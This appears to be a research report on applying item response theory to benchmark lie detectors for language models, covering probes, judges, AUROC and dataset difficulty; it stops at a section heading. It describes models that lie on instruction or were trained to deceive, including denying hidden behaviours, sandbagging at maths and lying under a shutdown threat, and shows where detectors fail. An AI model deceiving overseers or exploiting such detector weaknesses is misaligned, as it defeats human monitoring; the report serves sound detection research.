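# Measuring the difficulty of deception detection tasks with item response theory

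## Lie detectors, their scores and the item response model

A lie detector for a language model is any method that takes a transcript from the model and scores it for whether the model is lying. Developers and safety researchers want such detectors for auditing models, monitoring them in use and investigating failures afterwards. They compare detectors by running them on transcripts already labelled honest or lying, and the results depend heavily on which transcripts the set contains. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with the same problem in exams. It estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. For lie detection, the detectors would be the test takers and the transcripts would be the questions.

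### Lies and the methods for catching them

Most research on lying in language models uses a minimal definition of a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) start from the philosopher Don Fallis's account, in which a speaker lies by stating something they believe to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Did you lie?* and note that everyday usage usually also requires an intent to deceive. Philosophers and engineers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so experimenters use a substitute they can check. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. By this standard, a model lies if it says the Eiffel Tower is in London after saying it is in Paris when asked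 neutrally. If the model never had the fact right, its wrong answer is a mistake, or "hallucination".

Three kinds of detector recur in the literature, and they use different evidence. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the subject model, the model whose statements are being judged. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). A well-known probe is the Apollo probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Cooney and colleagues rebuilt. They gave the subject model short factual statements under a system prompt that called for either honesty or deception, recorded the activations at a single layer, and trained a classifier to tell the two conditions apart. A linear classifier of this kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total is taken as a sign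 of deception. At test time, the score of a reply is the average over its tokens.

These probes differ more in their training data than in their architecture. All eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined are linear, but one was trained on a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no", to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, while another was trained on a dataset of 129,776 responses.

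A judge is a second language model prompted to classify whether a transcript contains a lie. Cooney and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, the subject model's reply and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They did not give it the system prompt, which might have contained the instruction to lie. The judge output a confidence score from 0 to 10, and they counted a score of 8 or more as a verdict of lying.

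The remaining kind of detector asks the model follow-up questions. After a possible lie, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked the model 48 fixed yes/no questions, resetting the conversation each time so that no answer could influence the next. Half of the questions concern lying, ten are factual, and fourteen are ambiguous or nonsensical ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). A logistic regression uses the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the earlier statement was a lie. They trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to, yet it also worked on other models without retraining, a result they said they did not fully understand.

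These types of detector overlap. The Did-You-Lie probe of Cooney and colleagues reads the subject model's activations at the answer token when the model is asked whether it has just lied, and ignores the answer itself. In practice, the access a detector requires matters more than its type. A probe needs the model's internals, a follow-up classifier needs the ability to rewind the conversation, and a judge needs only the text.

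### Labelled sets and scores

Testing a lie detector requires knowing which transcripts contain lies, and the easiest way to know is to prompt the model to lie. To build the Varied Deception dataset, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions, used another model to remove those with wrong or non-unique answers, and kept the ones that the subject model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question then produced two transcripts, one with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and one with a system prompt that pushed the model to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. They used 64 prompts of each kind and produced about 5,000 transcripts. Half of the lying prompts also included an instruction to maintain the lie if challenged, which targets detectors that ask follow-up questions.

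*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses part of Liars' Bench, a public collection. The rule for lies in that part is slightly stricter. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The part has more than 5,000 transcripts per model, covering about 450 statements with 6 to 12 transcripts each.

Lies told on instruction may not resemble lies that a model has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues therefore also trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers give a behaviour in order to study it. One assumes that its user is a woman, tailors its answers accordingly, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The experimenters used the chain of thought as evidence of a lie, and dropped every transcript in which it showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

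Most lie detectors return a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a transcript is labelled a lie. The standard measures of a detector's performance differ in how they treat that choice. Suppose a detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest transcripts the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest transcript. In the example, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance performance, and 0 means that the detector scores every honest transcript higher than every lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found that one probe scored 0.000 on a set in which the model played a character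 who held false beliefs.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest transcripts passed, so it depends on the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the example detector catches two of three lies and passes two of three honest transcripts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.35, the same detector catches all three lies and still passes two honest transcripts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Averaging the two shares prevents a detector from scoring well just by favoring the more common class. If 90% of transcripts are honest, a detector that passes everything has an accuracy of 0.9 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

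False alarms are the main constraint in monitoring, since nearly all traffic is presumably honest. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate (the share of honest transcripts wrongly flagged) at about 1% and report the share of lies caught at that rate. For the example detector to raise no false alarms, its threshold must be above 0.7, and it then catches one lie in three.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception at a low false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect AI agents that misreport what they have done in email, shopping and similar tasks. Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the runs with such claims at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. Only 37 runs were positive, so these percentages represent 7, 21 and 37 runs,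 and a few different results would change them considerably. The false-positive rate also applies to single turns of a conversation. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a rate of 1% per turn would flag roughly 15% of honest runs of that length if false alarms were independent across turns. The labels record an automated auditor's finding that a report misled the user, which is not quite the same as a finding that the agent said something it believed was false.

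Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Cooney and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. On the trained model organisms, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52 at this threshold. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold barely separated them. Small choices in setting the threshold can also have a large effect. When the same team corrected what they took to be an error in the original Apollo code, the share of lies caught on a role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

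All of these scores also depend on the transcripts used to compute them. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies from the same models was 0.85. A reader who saw only that figure would rate the probe much higher than one who saw only the 0.52. Neither figure alone is enough to determine how much of the result is due to the detector and how much to the set of transcripts.

### The item response model

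Examiners have long faced this problem. If two pupils each get 14 out of 20 questions right, but one sat an easy paper and the other a hard one, their equal marks do not mean equal ability. The result sheet, however, shows only the marks. *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) explains that large testing programmes instead report scaled scores, which take the difficulty of each edition's questions into account.

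Item response theory gets there by modelling single answers rather than totals. Its main assumption is that a test taker's chance of answering a given question correctly depends on one characteristic of the test taker. Psychometricians call it ability; for detectors, "skill" is the better word, and the usual symbol is θ (theta). A question, or in this case a labelled transcript, is an item. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, an item also has a single characteristic, its difficulty *b*:

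P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between skill and difficulty, θ − b. When the two are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half, so an item's difficulty is the skill at which a detector is equally likely to succeed or fail. For example, a hypothetical detector with θ = 1 has a gap of 2 on an easy item with b = −1, so P = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. On an item with b = 1, P = 0.50. On a hard item with b = 3, the gap is −2 and P = 0.12. Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7.

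The formula can also be used to compare the two pupils. Rearranged, it gives θ = *b* + ln(P/(1 − P)), and for 14 correct answers out of 20 the logarithm is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If every question on the easy paper had difficulty −1 and every question on the hard paper had difficulty 1 (invented figures), the first pupil's ability would be −0.15 and the second's 1.85. This comparison requires knowing the questions' difficulties on a common scale. Adding the same constant to every θ and every *b* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, usually the average of the group that took the test. If two papers share neither questions nor test takers, the model cannot place them on a common scale.

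Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, tried this kind of adjustment on a neural network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They had nearly a thousand crowd workers answer each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, one easier and one harder, fitted item response models to the answers, and placed the network on the workers' scale. On the "neither" pairs, the network's accuracy fell from 88% on the easier set to 83% on the harder one, while its θ barely moved, from 0.42 to 0.44. On contradictions, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 78.9%, while θ rose somewhat, from 1.54 to 1.78. On the easier "follows from" pairs, the network was 96.5% accurate, but its θ was slightly below the average worker's because the workers found those pairs easy too. Lalor and colleagues fitted the two sets separately, so the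 values of θ are comparable between sets only if the two crowds were about equally good.

The Rasch model treats all items as equally sharp, and they often are not. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The larger *a* is, the steeper the curve. When *a* is large, detectors with ability just below the item's difficulty mostly fail and those just above it mostly succeed. When *a* is small, success on the item is weak evidence of skill. Under the Rasch model, two test takers who answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same θ, whichever items they got right. Under the two-parameter model, success on items with a larger *a* counts for more towards θ, and Lalor and colleagues found that some workers had more correct answers than others but a lower estimated ability.

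A three-parameter model puts a floor under the curve, for test takers who know nothing but guess:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, *c* might be near 0.25. When *c* is above zero, the difficulty *b* is the skill at which the chance of success is halfway between *c* and 1, rather than 0.5. The table gives the probabilities for the same invented detector (θ = 1) under several settings.

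| Item | a = 0.5, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 2, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Matched (b = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hard (b = 3) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A floor of 0.5 is probably wrong for lie detectors, even though every transcript is either honest or lying. A weak detector with a strict threshold passes nearly everything, so it is right about almost every honest transcript and wrong about almost every lie. Some detectors also do worse than guessing, which a floor of 0.5 does not allow. When von Klinski and colleagues built a set in which the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it, every earlier probe but one had an AUROC below 0.4.

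Evidence from related fields favours the two-parameter model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted all these models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Adding a guessing term improved the fit on one benchmark by one common criterion and on none by a stricter one. Lalor and colleagues likewise found no significant guessing in the items they kept. However, the test takers in these studies were language models and people, and lie detectors may behave differently.

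### From exam halls to AI evaluation

Frederic Lord, at the American testing organisation ETS, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed item response theory independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Its use spread once computers could handle the estimation, and the GRE and GMAT admission tests now rely on it. Lalor and colleagues believed that their 2016 study was the first to apply it to language technology. They needed human crowds to calibrate the items, but later work used the answers of AI systems instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list several such projects: tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which shrink large capability benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their questions, and Fluid Benchmarking, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. According to the forum post that accompanies *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar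 model to combine around 40 whole benchmarks into one scale. By 2026 researchers had applied the method to safety testing, in the 192-model study and in concurrent work by Spagliardi and colleagues on adaptive safety tests.

In nearly all of this work, the test taker is a model answering questions. A few studies come closer to lie detection by testing systems that make judgements. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies item response theory to language models that mark pupils' answers, and cites other work that uses it to check the reliability of language models as judges. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) and *FIBER* (2026) treat detectors of AI-written text as the test takers and the texts as the items. A search of preprints from June 2025 onward found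 no study that does the same with lie detectors for language models, but it did not cover forums or the wider web, so an informal attempt may exist.

One practical obstacle is the number of detectors needed. Livingston puts the minimum for an adequate calibration at about 150 responses per item for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, and adds that many experts would ask for more. In lie detection, a response to an item is one detector's verdict on one transcript, but Cooney and colleagues compared only four detectors, and von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes with one of their own.

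## Checking whether easy and uneven datasets distort a comparison

Even with too few detectors to fit an item response model, an analyst can find some distortions in published scores. The analyst can list each detector's score on each dataset, mark the scores near the maximum or at chance, count the errors that separate the leading detectors, and recompute the ranking with the datasets weighted differently.

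### Ceilings and floors

A dataset that every detector solves is no use for ranking them. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Most scores are close to the maximum, so even detectors of different skill have scores that differ by a point or less. A floor effect is the same problem on a dataset so hard that every detector does about as well as guessing.

Easy and uneven datasets both appeared in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest that ranked teams' lie detectors by average AUROC across its test datasets. Before the final test, teams could measure their progress on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI, one of the competing teams, reports in its *aletheia retrospective* that the organisers' baseline judge averaged 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus, while EleutherAI's own text-only detector averaged 0.966 and 0.885. EleutherAI therefore led the baseline by only 0.005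 on Iris but by 0.33 on Notus, and the two methods would have looked about equal on Iris alone. The baseline's average over both sets, 0.758, is about 0.2 away from its score on each.

A dataset can be near the ceiling by one measure and well below it by another. The same judge ranked the Iris transcripts well but had a balanced accuracy of only 0.821 on them, because its threshold was in the wrong place. The check is worth repeating for every measure a study reports.

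In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a formal test for ordinary AI benchmarks. If the gap between the best and fifth-best models is less than 1.96 times its standard error, the benchmark does not distinguish the top models. They call such a benchmark saturated if the top scores are also near the ceiling, and stagnated if the models are tied at a low level. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined showed saturation. Their standard error is deliberately large, since it treats a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so their test finds ties more readily than the textbook formula would.

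None of this evidence comes from lie detectors, but the distinction between saturated and stagnated datasets is useful for them because the remedies differ. A saturated set of transcripts needs harder lies. It would be a mistake to discard a stagnated set because it fails to separate today's detectors, since it may contain the lies that researchers most want to catch.

Counting the items at the maximum score takes little work and is a useful addition to any table of averages. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of planning agents, did this and found that with Claude, its strongest model, the comparisons that failed to reach significance were those in which both conditions were near the ceiling. Lie-detection researchers have had the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got inconclusive results from fine-tuning larger models, partly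 because a prompt alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

An AUROC can differ from 0.5 and still be "at chance", because a detector whose scores carry no information will rarely get exactly 0.5. With *m* lies and *n* honest transcripts, such a detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). For 50 of each, the standard deviation is 0.058, so an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 is compatible with guessing. For 139 lies and 2,000 honest transcripts, the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55.

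For probes, this range can be much too narrow. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a part of Liars' Bench in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. They built 1,000 detectors by assigning random weights to the model's activations. The middle 95% of these detectors' AUROCs extended up to 0.926.

The likely reason is that the lies and the honest answers are worded differently. Of the 139 lies in the set, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916. Almost any set of weights will respond to such a difference in one direction or the other, so a probe's AUROC of 0.9 on this set is poor evidence that it detects lying.

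### The errors behind a ranking

Suppose two hypothetical detectors, X and Y, each classify 200 easy items and 200 hard ones. X classifies 99% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones correctly, and Y 97% and 70%. On the easy items X makes two errors and Y makes six, so X's lead comes from four transcripts. On the hard items X makes 80 errors and Y makes 60.

The strength of either lead depends on how often the detectors disagree. Suppose that Y also misclassifies both of the easy items that X gets wrong. The detectors then disagree on four easy items, and X is right on all four. If a coin toss settled each disagreement, one detector or the other would win all four about one time in eight, so X's lead could easily be luck. Now suppose that Y alone is right on 50 hard items and X alone is right on 30. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about three times in a hundred.

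This calculation requires results for individual transcripts, which a table of averages does not contain. An analyst who has only averages can still convert the percentages to counts, which is often enough to show that a lead of one or two points on an easy set is only a handful of transcripts.

### Other mixes, other winners

The ranking of X and Y can also reverse when only the mix of easy and hard items changes. If 90% of the items in a test are easy, X scores 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1%, and Y scores 94.3%. If half are easy, X scores 79.5% and Y scores 83.5%. X leads by 2 points on easy items and trails by 10 on hard ones, so they tie when the share of easy items is 10/(10 + 2), or about 83%, and X wins only above that share.

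Re-ranking is unnecessary if one detector leads on every dataset, because it then also leads in every weighted average of the dataset scores.

Real detectors seldom have such a clear lead. The next table gives AUROCs from Al Zami and colleagues for three detectors of lies by Llama 3.3 70B. Two are probes trained the same way on different layers of the network. The third doesn't require labelled lies. To build it, the researchers had the model play honest and deceptive characters, and took the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of role. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

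| Dataset (transcripts) | Probe, layer 20 | Probe, layer 40 | Role-play direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself (267) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions (2,134) | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge (2,139) | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insider trading (1,080) | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Lies on instruction (5,432) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| **Average of all five** | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
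| **Average without denials** | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| **Average without insider trading** | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Averaged over all five datasets, the layer-40 probe beats the layer-20 probe by 0.10, but without the denials it loses by 0.08. The role-play direction leads the layer-40 probe by 0.12 over all five, but the two tie without insider trading. Each of these rankings depends on a single dataset, and Al Zami and colleagues warn that one dataset can decide the result for a model. The plain average also gives a dataset of 267 transcripts the same weight as one of 5,432. Weighting by number of transcripts would be no less arbitrary, because lies on instruction would then make up about half of the result.

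The largest reversal in their paper involves a direction built from flattering and blunt characters, with no deceptive role. They tested how well nine methods carried over from one set to the others, and this direction came last with an average of 0.663. When they left out the denials, it came first with 0.936. Leaving them out helps partly because the direction ranks the denials backwards, so a classifier trained on them learns to reverse it and then ranks the other sets the wrong way round.

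Re-ranking should use averages of per-dataset AUROCs, not a single AUROC for the pooled transcripts, because pooling also compares lies from one dataset with honest transcripts from another. Suppose two datasets each contain one lie and one honest transcript. A detector scores the lie at 0.9 and the honest transcript at 0.7 in the first dataset, and at 0.5 and 0.3 in the second. It separates each dataset perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the lie at 0.5 scores below the honest transcript at 0.7. A low pooled AUROC may therefore only mean that the detector's scores run higher in some datasets than in others.

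### What a gain in AUROC is worth

Equal steps in AUROC do not represent equal improvements. Suppose the scores of honest transcripts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of lies follow one with the same spread and mean d′. The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest transcript's score then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive, which is the AUROC, is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the separation gives:

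d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

An improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 raises d′ from 2.90 to 3.29, a gain of about 0.39. This is more than nine times the gain from an improvement of 0.70 to 0.71, which raises d′ by about 0.04, from 0.74 to 0.78.

Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard may therefore be more meaningful than they look. In AUROC, EleutherAI's lead over the baseline judge was about 60 times as large on Notus as on Iris. In d′, the lead is about 1.5 on Notus and 0.1 on Iris, a ratio of 16. Compression near the ceiling explains some of the contrast between the datasets, but most of it remains after the conversion to d′.

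The conversion also magnifies noise. With 100 lies and 100 honest transcripts there are 10,000 pairs, and one honest transcript that scores above every lie puts 100 of them in the wrong order. This lowers AUROC by 0.01, so one transcript could account for the whole difference between 0.98 and 0.99. At an AUROC of exactly 1, d′ is infinite.

The assumption of equal, normal spreads can also fail. Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.979 for their false-claims probe, which converts to a d′ of 2.88. Under the assumption, a detector with that d′ would catch about 71% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, but theirs caught 18.9%. The comparison is loose because their false-positive rate applies to single turns, but the gap is still a good reason to use d′ to compare AUROCs, not to predict how a monitor will perform.

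### Scores below one half

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give a clear example of how far one detector's scores can spread. They trained a logistic probe on labelled honest and deceptive replies, including 1,000 examples from a collection of lies called DolusChat. They then tested it on four parts of Liars' Bench, with Mistral Small 3.1 24B as the subject model. Two-thirds of the way through the network's layers, the probe had these AUROCs:

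| Dataset | Probe from other data | Probe trained within the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Secret knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

For the right-hand column, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The high scores mean that the model's activations do differ between lies and honest answers in all four sets, so the low scores on the left are not due to a missing signal. The columns are not exactly comparable, because the probe on the left averages over the model's reply, while the probes on the right read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the reply was deceptive. The researchers ran no significance tests, though these are hardly necessary for gaps this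 large.

The left column averages 0.46, which is near chance, because the probe works fairly well on one set, is close to chance on another, and ranks two sets backwards. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest transcripts tend to score higher than lies. At 0.13, a random lie outscores a random honest transcript only 13% of the time, so reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.87. But reversing the scores on every set would also turn the 0.84 on false claims into 0.16, and choosing which sets to reverse requires labels for them. In use, a detector with an AUROC of 0.13 is worse than one at 0.5 because it tends to flag honest replies rather than lies.

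Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The wording of the denials offers a simpler explanation. On the Llama version of the set, a detector that treated "I don't know" as a sign of honesty would have an AUROC of about 0.08. The set used with Mistral is different, but a similar imbalance in wording could produce an AUROC of 0.13 even if the model doesn't represent the two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

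Other figures in the paper also support looking at more than one number. A fifth of the way through the layers, the same kind of probe scored 0.64 on the wrong answers to hazardous questions, so that set is moderately easy or badly inverted depending on which layer the probe reads. At the deeper layer, the probe still flagged 76% of the lies in that set, which would look like decent detection without the AUROC of 0.31. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also reports a wide spread, with one probe scoring 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another.

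### Prompted and trained lies

Differences between datasets matter most when the easy ones share a feature that real cases may lack. Being told to lie may be such a feature, so Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on prompted lies and on lies learned in training. The detectors were the Apollo probe, the Did-You-Lie probe, the judge, and a classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions, modeled on the work of Pacchiardi and colleagues.

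For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues ran the detectors on the Varied Deception set with 31 openly available subject models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For trained lies, they used 13 model organisms, made by training seven hidden behaviours into two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The behaviours include inventing academic citations and deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. The researchers dropped one of the 14 combinations because it would not lie consistently. They asked each organism directly about its hidden behaviour, which it denies, and asked similar control questions about behaviours it does not have, which it answers honestly. They retrained every detector except the judge for each organism, so a poor score cannot result from moving a probe from one model to another.

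The medians for the three retrained detectors fell steeply from prompted lies to trained ones on the corresponding models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

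The order also changes, with Did-You-Lie going from the lowest balanced accuracy of the three on prompted lies to the highest on trained lies. But Apollo has a higher AUROC than Did-You-Lie on prompted lies and the same AUROC on trained ones. Most of Did-You-Lie's advantage on trained lies therefore seems to come from a threshold that carries over better rather than from better ranking of the transcripts.

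The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This figure overstates the judge's ability, because the judge reads the same chain of thought that Cooney and colleagues used to confirm the lies. Lies that the judge would have missed were therefore less likely to be included in the test.

Whether a lie was prompted or trained does not fully determine how hard it is to detect. Cooney and colleagues also instructed a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie to conceal that it knew the user's gender. Apollo and the unrelated questions were again at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, while Did-You-Lie reached 0.85. The kind of lie was enough to make Apollo and the unrelated questions fail, while training the model to lie seems to have lowered Did-You-Lie's accuracy.

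The mix of subject models can also distort a comparison. On Varied Deception, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable subject models. The judge had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95 for 17 of the subject models, which leaves little room for a better detector to show an advantage. It scored only 0.52 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which write no separate chain of thought, so the judge had only their replies to assess. Apollo beat the judge by 0.84 to 0.53 on Llama but lost by 0.89 to 0.99 on Kimi K2.5, so a study's choice of subject models alone could put either detector first.

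The organisms may not stay hard for long. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a new probe with a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of them, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. However, the new probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts, read the chain of thought and was tested only on the organisms built on the newer Qwen model, so the gap does not isolate the difference between the probes.

### When a plain average is enough

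A plain average is the right summary when the mix of test items matches the intended use. If a company draws a random sample of the conversations it wants to monitor and labels them accurately, it should choose the detector that does best on that sample, even if most of the items are easy. The company still has to pick a measure that suits the job, such as the share of lies caught at a tolerable rate of false alarms. An average is also safe for choosing between detectors when one leads on every dataset by more than chance would explain.

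Nobody can draw such a sample of the lies that worry safety researchers most because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, there are no real examples of highly capable, misaligned models lying strategically about their goals. An analyst can instead report the mix at which two detectors tie and let readers apply their own expectations. If we treat their medians as averages, Apollo and Did-You-Lie tie when prompted lying makes up about 76% of the test and trained lying makes up the rest. Did-You-Lie is the better choice for someone who expects a smaller share of cases to resemble prompted lying, at least with the thresholds Cooney and colleagues used.

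## Turning detector outputs into right and wrong answers

An item response model needs a response matrix, a table with a row for each detector and a column for each transcript. Each cell contains a 1 if the detector classified that transcript correctly and a 0 if it did not, so AUROCs or averages are not enough. An exam produces this table almost automatically, because every pupil answers the same questions and every answer is right or wrong. With lie detectors, the analyst first has to decide what counts as one transcript, what counts as one detector, and what score threshold to use for classifying a transcript as a lie. The choice of threshold alone can make lies look much harder to classify than honest transcripts.

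### What counts as an item

Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for datasets for the Aletheia's Quest contest, asks that each item include the name of the model that wrote the text, the full conversation, and a label for whether the last message is a lie. That message must come from the assistant, and everything before it is context. If an agent lies in its third message and tells the truth in its tenth, the conversation yields two items, one ending with the third message and one ending with the tenth.

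The model's name belongs in the item because the label depends on what that model believes. To build a small dataset that shows this, EleutherAI researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired all 120 questions with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie on the first 60 questions and honest on the rest, and a different subject model would have different labels.

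An analyst could instead treat the liar as the item and estimate how hard each subject model is to catch. Research on people once seemed to support this approach, because a 2008 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo concluded that people differ very little in how well they catch lies, while liars differ more in how easily others catch them. But most studies could not separate the effect of the liar from the effect of the particular lie. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* separated them by using several messages from each sender and more than 45,000 judgements. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, and differences between senders explained none. Some senders may look honest whether or not they are lying, which makes their true statements easy to classify and their lies hard, so the two effects cancel out in the sender's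 average.

Subject models may differ from each other more than human senders do, especially since some write out a chain of thought and others don't. It is therefore worth recording which subject model produced each transcript, but the transcript is still the safer choice of item.

### Lies and their honest twins

Many items come in pairs, such as a lie and an honest answer to the same trivia question in Cooney and colleagues' Varied Deception set. Item response models assume that, for a detector of known skill, getting one item right is independent of getting another right. Pairs probably violate this assumption, and the correlation can be positive or negative. A judge that knows the capital of Honduras can pass the true reply and flag the false one, so it tends to get both right. A detector that reacts to the topic tends to give both replies a high score, so it gets the lie right and the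 honest reply wrong.

Three judges from different model families reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on EleutherAI's identical apologies, although the replies contained no clue. A simple check of whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Judges apparently use their own knowledge to guess what the subject model knows, and twins require the same knowledge.

Ignoring the dependence gives the wrong margin of error. If a detector's results on twins have a correlation of *r* after accounting for skill, 200 transcripts in 100 pairs measure its accuracy about as precisely as 200/(1 + *r*) independent ones. That is 133 transcripts for *r* = 0.5, and 400 for *r* = −0.5. The effect is greater in larger clusters. If each of the 450 or so statements in the instructed-lie part of Liars' Bench had 12 transcripts, and the correlation between any two transcripts of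 the same statement were 0.5, the 5,400 transcripts would give an estimate about as precise as 830 independent ones. These correlations are invented, because nobody seems to have published the real ones.

A practical solution is to record which underlying question each transcript came from. An analyst can then resample whole questions instead of single transcripts when computing margins of error, or add a term to the model for how much better or worse than expected each detector does on each question's transcripts. Psychometricians do the same for reading tests in which several questions refer to one passage, and call such a group of questions a testlet.

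Twins also differ in ways other than honesty. Hopkins and colleagues give a pair in which the subject model sees the same chess position twice. The system prompt in the honest version describes a strong chess program, while the one in the lying version contains a threat to shut the model down if its rating goes above 1,200. In another pair, the honest reply is the single word "Yes" and the lie is two sentences long. A detector could separate these pairs using the threat or the length of the reply. Hiding the system prompt from a judge, as Cooney and colleagues did, removes the threat as a cue. Hiding the prompt's effects from a probe is harder, because the activations at each token of a reply depend on everything before it in the context.

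### What counts as a test taker

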